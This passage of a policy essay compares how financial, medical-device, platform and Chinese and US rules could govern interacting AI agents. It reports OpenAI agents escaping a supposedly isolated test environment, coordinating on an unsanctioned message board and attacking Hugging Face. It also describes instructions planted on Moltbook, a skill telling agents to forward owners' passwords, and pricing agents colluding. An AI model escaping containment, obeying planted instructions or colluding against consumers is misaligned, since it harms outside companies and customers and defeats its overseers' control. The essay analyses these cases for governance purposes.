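EU venues must also be able to halt trading and must require members to test their algorithms, as the guide *Algorithmic trading* notes. Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers* reports that ESMA has sent the Commission revised rules on how venues set these halts and what they disclose about them. ESMA finished this work in April 2025.

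These measures reflect an older idea of *systemic risk* than the AI Act's. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites a standard definition from finance, the chance that a whole system fails and not just one of its components. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, but the dangerous part on May 6 was a simple selling program.

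### AI agents in brokerage accounts

General agents are now entering this regulated market. Some US retail brokers let customers connect agents from other companies to their accounts. According to a June 2026 letter to the SEC from seven members of Congress (Foster and Sherman, 2026), brokers state in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit these agents. The lawmakers ask who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, and whether agents trained on similar data could all trade the same way at once.

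The market access rule already covers a small part of this. The broker that gives orders access to an exchange must apply its limits to them, whether a person or an agent chose the shares. These limits would stop an order that is far too large, but they would not stop thousands of agents from making small, affordable purchases of the same share, or protect a customer whose agent invests badly within the limits.

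FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has also begun to treat agents as a separate subject. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a firm's supervisory and recordkeeping duties change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate content. In the EU, ESMA notes that AI used for algorithmic trading is not currently high-risk under the AI Act, so most of the duties that apply still come from financial law.

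### How the FDA clears AI software

With some exceptions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The seller's labels and advertising are important evidence of this intended use, as they are of intended purpose under the AI Act.

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo procedure, which creates a category that later products can use for comparison. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices.

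A narrow intended use makes the product testable. Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its maker can collect 300 scans, half from stroke patients, and report that the program flagged 135 of the 150 strokes and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 150 scans. Nobody can collect a comparable set of cases for an agent that does "any office task".

Updates were a problem for this system, because a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrained its model every three months might have needed four clearances a year. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. FDA guidance from December 2024, which the agency updated in August 2025, recommends three parts:

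- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The stroke program's plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that each version still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fresh test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The maker would not have to ask the FDA again before releasing a version that meets both conditions. It could not use the plan to add detection of brain tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

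In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its policy on software that advises doctors. It generally does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions for exemption. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. An agent that adjusts a patient's medication by itself would not qualify.

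### When two cleared devices interact

An FDA clearance covers a device for its own intended use, and the FDA does not test every combination of devices a hospital might install. Suppose a radiologist reads one scan every ten minutes, and a program for detecting strokes moves three suspected cases to the front of the queue. The last of them waits 20 minutes. If the hospital adds a second program that puts four suspected lung clots ahead of the strokes, the last stroke patient waits 60 minutes. Both programs work as cleared, and the patient may still be better off than with neither, but the stroke program helps less than its tests suggested.

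In guidance from 2017, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices that exchange data to design and test for the connections they expect. The guidance might not help here, because the two programs never exchange data and affect each other only through a shared queue. The hospital is probably the only party that can see the conflict.

The FDA has done better with automated insulin delivery. A glucose monitor measures a patient's blood sugar, a controller calculates a dose and a pump delivers it, and different companies may make the three parts. In 2018 and 2019 the FDA created a category for each part, with requirements for connecting it to the others. For example, the monitor has to meet accuracy standards and send its data reliably, and the pump has to keep the patient safe if it loses contact with the controller.

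With five monitors, four controllers and three pumps, this approach needs 12 assessments, one for each part, even though the parts can form 60 combinations. It works because each part has a fixed role and everyone knows which quantity matters. But an agent on an open platform may change roles, and might be a buyer in the morning and a reviewer in the afternoon.

### What carries over to general agents

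Change control plans could help with general agents if they covered limited functions. When an update to one model would change 3,300 agents on the invented platform, a plan could require the developer to repeat agreed tests of payments or file deletion before releasing it. Medicine's reliance on a single intended use is harder to apply to general agents, for the same reasons that the EU's high-risk classification is.

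The financial model depends on four things, and an open agent platform has only some of them.

An exchange needs a licence and must meet standards before it opens. Moltbook needed no such licence. Licensing agent platforms would achieve less than licensing exchanges, because two agents that meet on a platform can continue interacting by email or through a shared tool. Hacker and colleagues make the related point that financial markets are better defined than AI ecosystems.

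**Identified members.** RTS 6 requires a firm that gives clients direct access to a trading venue to vet them and assign each one a unique code. An open platform may not know who its members are or, as on Moltbook, how few owners are behind them. But full public identification may be unnecessary. If a client passes its access on to its own customers, RTS 6 requires the firm to distinguish those customers' orders but not to know who the customers are. A platform could similarly give each owner one code and apply limits to all of that owner's agents combined. With a daily limit of €200 per agent, an owner with 50 agents could spend €10,000 a day, while a daily limit of €1,000 per owner would prevent this. ESMA likewise expects firms to check the total size of an order as well as the pieces into which software divides it.

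Price bands work because a share has a recent price that everyone can see. Agents on an open platform exchange advice, files and promises as well as money, so no single number would show that something is wrong. Even where there is a price, a band detects only sudden movement. In the earlier example of two shops that both keep charging €10, a 5% band would never detect a problem, but it would block the first shop that tried to cut its price to €9.

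The operator of an open platform technically has the **power to halt** activity, since it can stop posts or disconnect agents. But a halt on one platform would not stop the same agents elsewhere, and nobody coordinates halts across platforms as US exchanges do across markets. Agents' actions are also harder to undo than trades. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of May 6 because they had records of them and authority over both sides, but a platform operator cannot recall an email that contains somebody's bank details. An abrupt halt could also interrupt agents halfway through a task, for instance after one agent has paid for a hotel room but before another has reserved it.

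## The platform as the regulated unit

A rule for platforms puts the duty on whoever runs the one where agents interact. The invented platform has a single operator, who can see messages that none of the 3,000 owners can see and can disconnect any of the 10,000 agents. The EU already has detailed rules for online platforms, but it wrote them for services whose users are people.

### Four things people call platforms

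The word "platform" covers at least four kinds of product, and the candidates for a legal duty differ in each.

| What people call a platform | Example | Who could hold a duty | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service where agents meet | Moltbook | The operator | Entry, messages and records |
| Marketplace for agents or tools | ClawHub | The operator and the sellers | Listings and downloads |
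| Cloud service for building agents | Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company and the customers who build agents on it | Computing, access to models, some logs |
| Open-source software | OpenClaw | The publisher, companies that sell products based on the code, and owners who run it | For the publisher, only future versions |

A marketplace can delist a malicious skill, but the skill stays on the machines of owners who have already installed it. A cloud company can suspend a customer, but the customer writes the agents' instructions. Strictly speaking, OpenClaw isn't a platform, because publishing code doesn't involve hosting, listing or connecting anyone's agents.

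### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, adds duties in layers. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2022) defines a *hosting service* as one that stores information at a user's request. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also disseminates this information to a potentially unlimited number of third parties, unless doing so is only a minor feature of another service. Moltbook fits the definition because anyone can read it. A cloud service for building agents is usually only a hosting service. A closed service where agents exchange private offers probably isn't an online platform either, even though agents can deceive one another just as well in private.

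Hosts are not liable for illegal content that they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they learn of it. They keep this protection even if they search for illegal content voluntarily, but no authority may impose a general duty to monitor what users store. Every host must let people report illegal content and must explain its removals. Online platforms have further duties, such as handling complaints, but firms with fewer than 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover are mostly exempt from these.

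Marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader can sell anything. A marketplace that learns of an illegal product must also warn everyone who bought it in the previous six months. These rules would suit a marketplace for agent tools, since buyers of a tool that steals passwords would hear about the theft and learn who sold it. But small firms are exempt here too, and a hobbyist who gives away a skill is probably not a trader.

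The heaviest duties begin at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission then designates the service as a very large online platform or search engine. Four months later, the service must have assessed the *systemic risks* that come from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. The DSA lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
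- harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

The service must reduce the risks it finds, for instance by changing its design or its recommendation algorithms, and an outside auditor checks its compliance. It must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. If Meta opened an agent network inside Facebook, which has 259 million monthly users in the EU, it would probably have to assess the risks first. A new website hosting the same network would have no such duty until the Commission designated it.

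Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA handles systemic risk better than the AI Act because it does not limit such risk to the most advanced technology or require an effect on the EU market. They still count interactions between agents among the risks missing from both laws. The DSA's wording is probably broad enough to include these interactions, since it covers risks from the use of a service as well as its design. But nothing on its list of systemic risks would prompt a company to look for two pricing agents that keep each other's prices high.

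The two laws also rely on each other. Hacker and colleagues point to a recital in the AI Act under which a model built into a designated platform is presumed to meet the Act's risk duties if the platform complies with the DSA. The presumption does not apply if significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. If the platform's assessment leaves out interactions between agents, the model's developer may not examine them either. Hacker and colleagues propose that companies assess the model and the platform together.

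### When the user is an agent

Under the DSA, a recipient is a "natural or legal person", so an agent cannot be one. The natural solution is to treat the agent's owner as the recipient and the agent as the owner's instrument, like software that publishes a newsletter on schedule. Whether content is illegal does not depend on who wrote it, so a defamatory post by an agent still counts. This reading is harder to apply when an agent decides by itself to join a forum and post there, because the DSA covers information that a recipient asked the service to store, and the owner did not specifically ask for that post. The owner's general permission would probably count as a request, although a court could disagree.

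Whether a platform reaches the DSA's threshold of 45 million recipients also depends on whom it counts. The DSA counts unique recipients, including people who only read, and lets a service leave out bots if it can do so without additional tracking. Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents would be 3.3% of the threshold, but their 17,000 owners are less than 0.04% of it. At 88 agents per owner, a platform with no human readers would need almost 4 billion agents to reach 45 million owners. Human readers are therefore far more likely than agents to push such a forum over the threshold, although they play no part in harms between agents.

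The DSA deals more directly with fake identities. A very large platform must consider inauthentic use and automated exploitation of its service in its risk assessment, and a recital mentions fake accounts and bots. These provisions treat bots as intruders among human users. On an agent forum, nearly every account is automated, so the operator would have to distinguish an owner who openly runs 50 agents from one who uses 50 agents to imitate 50 customers.

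### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT is the first stand-alone AI service in the DSA's top tier. On July 24, 2026, the European Commission's list of designated services contained search engines, shops, social networks and app stores, but no separate AI service. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation that dealt with the chatbot Grok through X, the designated platform that hosts it. In October 2025, it had also indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a designated service integrated them, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

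On August 31 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms, bringing the number of designated services to 28. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, they have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", which answers prompts partly by searching the web. As of early December, no forum or marketplace devoted to agents appears to have been added.

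The designation leaves open how much of ChatGPT the risk assessment must cover. The headline figure of 159.1 million counts people who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. That argument could naturally extend to an agent that searches for a hotel and then books it. But the DSA defines a search engine by its ability to search, in principle, all websites, and paying for a hotel has little to do with that.

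### Toolmakers and open-source software

The companies and volunteers who make agents' tools have few duties under the AI Act. It places duties on providers, deployers, importers, distributors, certain product manufacturers and providers' representatives in the EU. A database that returns stored flight prices infers nothing, so it is not an AI system, and its maker has none of these roles. The maker of a translation tool that runs on a neural network is probably a provider, but the tool is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

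A toolmaker whose product becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This works when the provider chooses a component months before launch, but an agent may find a tool in a registry and use it seconds later. If 30 owners on the invented platform screened job applicants, counted as providers and used ten tools each, they would need up to 300 agreements, some with toolmakers they didn't know.

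Gardhouse and colleagues find the same difficulty throughout the Act, which tacitly assumes that lawmakers can draw clear boundaries around a system and assign each party a distinct role. They call it a "many hands" problem when those boundaries and roles are unclear, and argue that duties to disclose information do not solve it. The toolmaker, for example, could describe its tool accurately to every customer and still not know that the tool's output misleads an agent three steps away.

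The Act also exempts toolmakers that publish under a free and open-source licence from having to make the written agreements. It exempts open-source AI systems too, unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules. Developers of open-source models can skip much of the technical documentation if they publish the model's parameters, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

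These exemptions are for software that nobody sells. Charging for a component, or for related support or hosting, can end them. The OpenClaw foundation would have few duties under the Act as long as it only publishes code, while Microsoft could not rely on the exemptions for its commercial product, Scout. This is a sensible way to protect volunteers, but the free version may run on far more machines, and an agent's effect on other agents doesn't depend on the price of its software.

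### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers some of the software that the AI Act leaves out. It applies to commercially supplied products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must assess security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A duty to report problems took effect earlier, on September 11, 2026 (Slaughter and May, 2026). A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

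The Act also covers *open-source software stewards*, which are legal entities, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use but do not sell it. The OpenClaw foundation seems to fit, since companies build products on its code. A steward needs a security policy, must cooperate with authorities and has some reporting duties, but authorities cannot fine it. Individual volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose have no duties under the Act.

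For agents, the Act would be most useful against faults that spread through shared tools. If attackers exploited a flaw in a commercial tool on the invented platform, the tool's manufacturer would have to report the attack and fix the flaw, even though the tool is not an AI system. But the Act defines software as computer code, and some skills are mostly instructions in plain English. A skill that tells an agent to forward its owner's passwords may contain no code, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers it.

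Hosted websites are mostly outside the Act because they are services, not products. Moltbook's exposed database was a clear security failure, but the forum probably would not have counted as a product. The Act also does not help when every component is secure but the agents together produce a bad result.

### Section 230 in the United States

US federal law mainly protects platforms from lawsuits. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". Such a provider is any person or entity wholly or partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The immunity has exceptions, including for federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

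Some lawyers might argue that this protection disappears when an agent writes the post. An agent is not a legal person, so the platform has to identify someone else as the other provider, most likely the agent's owner. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) shows why it can be hard to hold the owner responsible. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user never asked for the copying.

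The argument is weaker for an ordinary forum post. Someone can be partly responsible for creating information without being legally at fault for it, and an owner who installed, instructed and connected an agent is probably partly responsible for what it posts. On this reading, the platform would keep its immunity even if a court later found that the owner was not at fault.

A better argument applies when the platform helps create the content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. A company that supplies the model and the agents contributes much more than a website with an empty text box. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated text, but the Court decided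 the case without ruling on the immunity. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it should not cover generative AI.

The original Moltbook, where outsiders' agents posted, would therefore have a much better claim to immunity than Meta's planned network of its own Muse agents. EU law leads to a similar result, because the DSA does not protect a host when a recipient of its service acts under its authority or control.

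Section 230 also does not protect platforms from claims about something other than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim concerned the product's design. Someone suing over Moltbook's exposed keys could similarly argue that the claim concerns the company's own security. Even without immunity, a platform has no general duty to look for harms between agents, so the person suing still has to show that the platform broke some other rule.

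### What an operator can see and stop

The best argument for regulating platforms is that the operator can see patterns nobody else can. An owner whose agent read one of the 60 copies of a planted instruction on Moltbook would have seen a single odd message, while the operator could have found all 60 with a simple text search. Likewise, a shop owner on the invented platform sees one agent keeping its price at €10, but the operator can see whether 2,000 pricing agents have stopped undercutting one another.

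The EU's ban on general monitoring makes it harder to turn this into a duty. A law could not require an operator to check every message for illegal content, but it could probably require statistics on duplicate posts or price movements, because these reveal patterns without searching for illegal messages.

An operator also controls entry. It can limit the number of agents per owner or block new agents from using payments for a week. A model developer can't do this on someone else's service, and owners can only restrict their own agents.

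Some remedies only work if everyone adopts them. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, buyers' agents usually accepted the first offer, which rewards sellers for speed. A platform operator could hold all offers for 30 seconds and then show them together in random order. If only one owner made their agent wait, sellers would still compete on speed for all the others.

Finally, an operator can stop an interaction while it is happening. In *Agents of Chaos*, an unrelated suspension happened to keep Ash's false accusation off Moltbook, which shows that a platform can interrupt the spread of an error without repairing the agent. Moltbook had no control over the emails Ash had already sent.

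### Small platforms and fast growth

Most agent platforms would fall below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. The invented platform has 3,000 owners, and its operator may be small enough to be exempt from most of the ordinary platform rules as well. The threshold makes sense for disinformation, which does more damage when more people see it. But interactions between agents can cause serious harm on a much smaller service, as with the pricing agents that cost customers €36.5 million a year.

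A platform that will eventually qualify can still do damage before its duties begin. Suppose a new agent service has 15 million EU users in its first month and adds 15 million every month. Its six-month average would reach 52.5 million at the end of the sixth month. If the Commission designated it that day, the service's duties would begin in the tenth month, when it would have 150 million users. Enforcement takes even longer. According to PPC Land, the Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and in May 2026 fined it €200 million for a poor risk assessment. By comparison, Moltbook went from launch to its sale to Meta in less than two months.

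A legislator could use a different trigger, such as the number of active agents or the amount of money they can spend. Spending is harder to manipulate than the number of accounts. A threshold of €1 million a day, for example, would cover the invented platform if each of its 10,000 agents could spend €200 a day, for a total of €2 million. It would miss a forum where agents exchange only advice and files. Any low threshold would also cover many small companies, so the duties would have to be cheap enough for a firm with ten employees.

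### Agents without a shared operator

Platform rules also require an operator to regulate, but agents can interact without one. Two owners can run OpenClaw on their own computers and let their agents negotiate by email. The email companies carry the messages, but they hardly operate an agent platform, and few people would want them to read all private mail for signs of collusion. If a law made hosted services expensive, some owners might move their agents to such arrangements, where regulators could observe less.

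A harm can also involve several platforms. Suppose a buyer's agent reads fake reviews on a forum, chooses a seller on a marketplace and pays through a separate service. The forum operator sees 100 favourable reviews, the marketplace operator sees an ordinary order and the payment company sees a €40 transfer. Each could meet its duties and still miss the fraud. To find it, they would have to share records. A duty on a single platform does not achieve that, and sharing records raises privacy problems.

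### Gatekeepers

A law that makes operators responsible for what happens on their platforms also gives them more power over who may participate. An operator that has to control entry can exclude a competitor's agents and call this a safety measure. The risk is greatest when the operator has agents of its own, as Meta does. Large companies can also afford identity checks and monitoring more easily than small ones, so these requirements could drive out small platforms and leave agents' owners with fewer platforms to choose from.

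Operators may also exclude more than the law requires. The operators of Doubao and Qwen appear to have withdrawn all user-made agents because they could not easily tell which ones the new Chinese rules covered. An operator has the same incentive to exclude too many agents if it can be fined for harmful interactions but not penalized for rejecting harmless agents.

The DSA offers some protection against this. Hosts must give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and a trader that a marketplace turns away can complain. A very large platform must also consider users' fundamental rights when it reduces risks. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by limiting how companies it classes as "gatekeepers" can favour their own services. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that ChatGPT's designation as a search engine makes gatekeeper status for OpenAI more plausible, although the gatekeeper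 test is harder to meet. Like the DSA's top tier, these rules are for very large companies, so an operator that controls the only marketplace for a specialised type of agent could exclude anyone it liked long before it was big enough for the Act to apply.

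## The agent ecosystem as the regulated unit

A rule that applies to each platform separately can miss a fraud that runs from a review forum through a marketplace to a payment service. A law that regulated the agent ecosystem as a unit could cover all three steps, because the ecosystem includes all agents that can affect one another and whatever they share.

No legislature appears to have passed a law that regulates the agent ecosystem as a unit. China has the most developed plan, but so far it consists of policy and technical guidance. The main obstacle is that nobody can fine an ecosystem, because it has no bank account, address or directors.

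### Where an ecosystem ends

The words "can affect one another" need a limit. Reid and colleagues use a similarly broad test for a multi-agent system, in which agents can affect what each other does or knows. They count any channel as a link, including a message or a file that two agents both edit. Someone can map all the links among six agents in a company, but on the internet indirect links connect almost everyone.

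Suppose each of 10,000 agents deals with three others on average, and chance decides which. A standard formula for random networks gives the share S of agents that belong to one connected group:

S = 1 − e^(−3S)

The solution is about 0.94, so roughly 9,400 agents are connected, directly or indirectly, even though each deals with only a few others. Real agents don't choose their partners at random, so the exact figure would differ. But a legal definition that included every indirect link would soon cover most of the agents in the world.

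A drafter could instead define an ecosystem as a countable set of agents, such as all those that use a particular registry or payment service. It would then be clear which agents belong to the ecosystem on any given day, and the law could place a duty on the organisation that runs the shared service.

### Who could hold the duties

Environmental law already protects things that cannot be fined, such as rivers. Under the US Clean Water Act, if a river is too polluted, the state calculates how much of a pollutant the river can take each day and divides that amount among the sources, such as factories and sewage works, which must obey the limits. A law on agent ecosystems would similarly need to turn the condition of the ecosystem into duties for the parties within it, covering identity, protocols, incident data and spending limits. It would probably also need a public supervisor.

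The choice of duty-holder depends on how much governance the agents share. The three situations that Reid and colleagues distinguish form tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Basis for trust | Who can act | Source of the new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation | Its own agents, for example when errors cascade |
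| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | The shared framework vouches for its members | Each organisation, and whoever runs the framework | Other members' agents and incentives |
| Open environments: no central authority | Verification, or none at all | Each organisation for its own agents, and collective action for the rest | Unknown agents and the behaviour of whole populations |

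An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable they are. The hypothetical platform is federated as long as its operator's terms bind all 3,000 owners. If two agents move their negotiation to email, they are in an open environment.

Law is most needed in the open tier, because the parties there have the least power to fix problems themselves. Reid and colleagues map these gaps for policymakers but don't recommend policies. They also don't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as the sale of a used bicycle, though these would be common on an open platform.

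Agents can also leave the tier their owner placed them in. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack (as relayed by Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). One company governed all the agents, so this should have been the easiest tier to control, but the damage was at another company.

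### China's Implementation Opinions

On May 8, 2026, three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, sees no need for a separate legal category for agents.

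The Opinions distinguish three levels of decision authority. Some decisions belong only to the user, some need the user's authorisation, and the agent may make the rest itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and to overrule them. In the bicycle example, an agent might search listings by itself but need permission to pay. The Opinions leave it to later rules to set which decisions belong at which level.

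These levels help when an agent exceeds its instructions, but they do little about two pricing agents that keep each other's prices high, because both owners have authorised their agents to set prices.

The Opinions come closest to regulating an ecosystem when they discuss the "intelligent internet". They propose exploring registration platforms where agents would have digital identities, declare their capabilities and find one another. People could look up an agent's developer, its interface protocols and its compliance certificates. The Opinions promote a common Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) and call for research on trusted connections, payments and ways to resolve conflicts between agents. They also propose sharing information about security risks in the supply chain, which would include agents' tools.

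Although China's plan is for an ecosystem, the strictness of its rules would still depend on the application, which is close to the EU's approach of regulating applications by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators would decide where companies may use agents and could require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and everyday entertainment, the plan would rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

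The Opinions have no commencement date and no penalties, so a company can't be fined for breaching them. Many of their provisions tell agencies to "explore" or "encourage" something. The government's English-language site, gov.cn, calls the document guidelines, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* (2026) records only its adoption on May 8. Some commentary claims, without support in the text, that the Opinions became enforceable on July 15, 2026. The commentators probably confused them with the separate measures on humanlike interaction services, which took effect that day, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A company could violate those measures with an AI companion.

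### One code for each agent

On June 26, China's standards body announced a seven-part series on how agents connect, which sets out part of this plan in technical detail. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), the parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and the use of tools. More than 70 companies and other organisations helped write them.

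Identity works roughly as follows:

1. An agent's provider applies to a registration service, which verifies the agent.
2. The service opens an account, assigns a code that belongs to that agent alone and issues credentials.
3. Before two agents interact, each checks the other's identity, and the results determine what access each one gets.
4. The service can later suspend the agent, reactivate it or revoke its identity.

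If agents needed a registered identity, a registrar could suspend an agent on every platform where other agents check the register. Such a system could have been used against the agents that planted instructions on Moltbook. But authentication only establishes which agent sent a message, so a registered agent can still pass on a hostile instruction it read in a tool's description.

A unique code for each agent also does not stop one owner from registering many agents. The seller in the earlier example who created 96 extra identities to post favourable reviews could obtain 96 valid codes. To prevent this, a registry must link every code to a verified owner. The owner can stay anonymous as long as a platform can see that the 96 agents belong to the same owner.

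The series is guidance, not law. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that the authorities plan to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Every agent operating in China might then need one.

On July 1, Chinese authorities approved work on a separate mandatory standard setting security requirements for agents offered to the public, with China Mobile among the lead drafters, according to SESEC's *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* (2026). Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, lists the risks behind it as information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. A tester could find most of these in a single agent. In late July, China opened a consultation on another draft standard, which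 covers interaction. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access controls for contact between agents, and between agents and tools.

### Senator Warner's registry

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a registry run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the AI AGENT Act. He published a draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Under the bill, the provider registers, not each agent, although Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes the registry as one for "trusted AI agents".

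The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is mainly meant to promote competition. It would require large platforms to admit outside agents that their users have chosen, so that someone could send their own shopping agent to Amazon. The June draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so the invented platform is far too small to be covered. Its definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so an OpenClaw owner would have to register before using the new access to a large platform.

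Providers could register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or an independent certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. An agent would have to protect its user's data, follow the user's reasonable expectations and record its actions in real time. If an agent broke these duties, the FTC could remove its provider from the register, and the provider would lose its right of access to every large platform. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

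One provision of the draft would bar an agent from passing its user's authority to an agent that somebody else operates unless the user had specifically agreed and the second agent had the same duties. If an AI travel agent handed a booking to a hotel chain's agent with permission to spend $800, the traveller would have to approve that transfer and could revoke it. This usefully limits long chains of delegation, in which it becomes unclear who authorised the last step.

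The duties in Warner's proposal protect an agent's user but not the other people its actions affect. A shopkeeper's agent that joins other agents in keeping prices high, for example, serves the shopkeeper well. The proposal therefore regulates agents' loyalty more than the ecosystem, although the registry could later be used to impose other duties.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* points out that the scheme also depends on things that don't exist yet. Agents would need a reliable way to learn a consumer's interests, for instance, and consumers would need to understand what their agents do.

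### Standards at NIST and guidance in Singapore

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, is working on the same problem without a registry. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked how organisations could adapt their existing login and permission systems for agents. Companies don't have to follow the results unless a law or contract makes them binding.

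Warner's draft would give NIST a larger role. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write standards that let a user grant an agent limited authority, revoke that authority immediately and check afterwards what the agent did.

Protocol standards can prevent some harms more cheaply than supervision can. A shared message format could include the compulsory fields that would have helped the booking agent. A protocol could also give each conversation a counter that falls by one with every reply, like the one internet routers use to discard packets that have travelled too long. If the counter had started at 50, the two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that talked for nine days would have had to stop after 50 replies or ask a person for permission to continue. A law could require platforms and companies that sell agents to support such a format, even if a foundation with no legal duties maintains it.

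Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, released in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users how to use it responsibly. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a note from the University of Hong Kong, contrasts this bottom-up approach with China's top-down one. Reid and colleagues list Singapore's framework among guidance for governing single agents. That classification seems right because the framework's advice mostly helps an organisation control what it deploys, and an open platform with 3,000 owners would still need somebody to look at all of them together.

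### Incidents, limits and a supervisor

Combining reports from several platforms can reveal a fault that looks like random error on each one. Suppose a popular tool starts to return hostile text, and three platforms each record four odd failures in a day. Each operator might ignore four failures, but a shared database would contain 12 involving the same tool. A companion bill to Warner's, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Voluntary reporting would probably help more with faulty tools, which harm everyone, than with collusion, which benefits the agents' owners.

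Spending limits have a similar weakness if each platform sets its own. An owner with a limit of €1,000 a day on each of five platforms can spend €5,000 a day. A common limit requires somebody to keep a running total, which payment companies can do more easily than forums because they handle the money. They could also pause payments from one type of agent across all platforms, which would resemble the coordinated trading halts on US exchanges more closely than any single platform's action could. Spending limits don't affect agents that exchange only advice.

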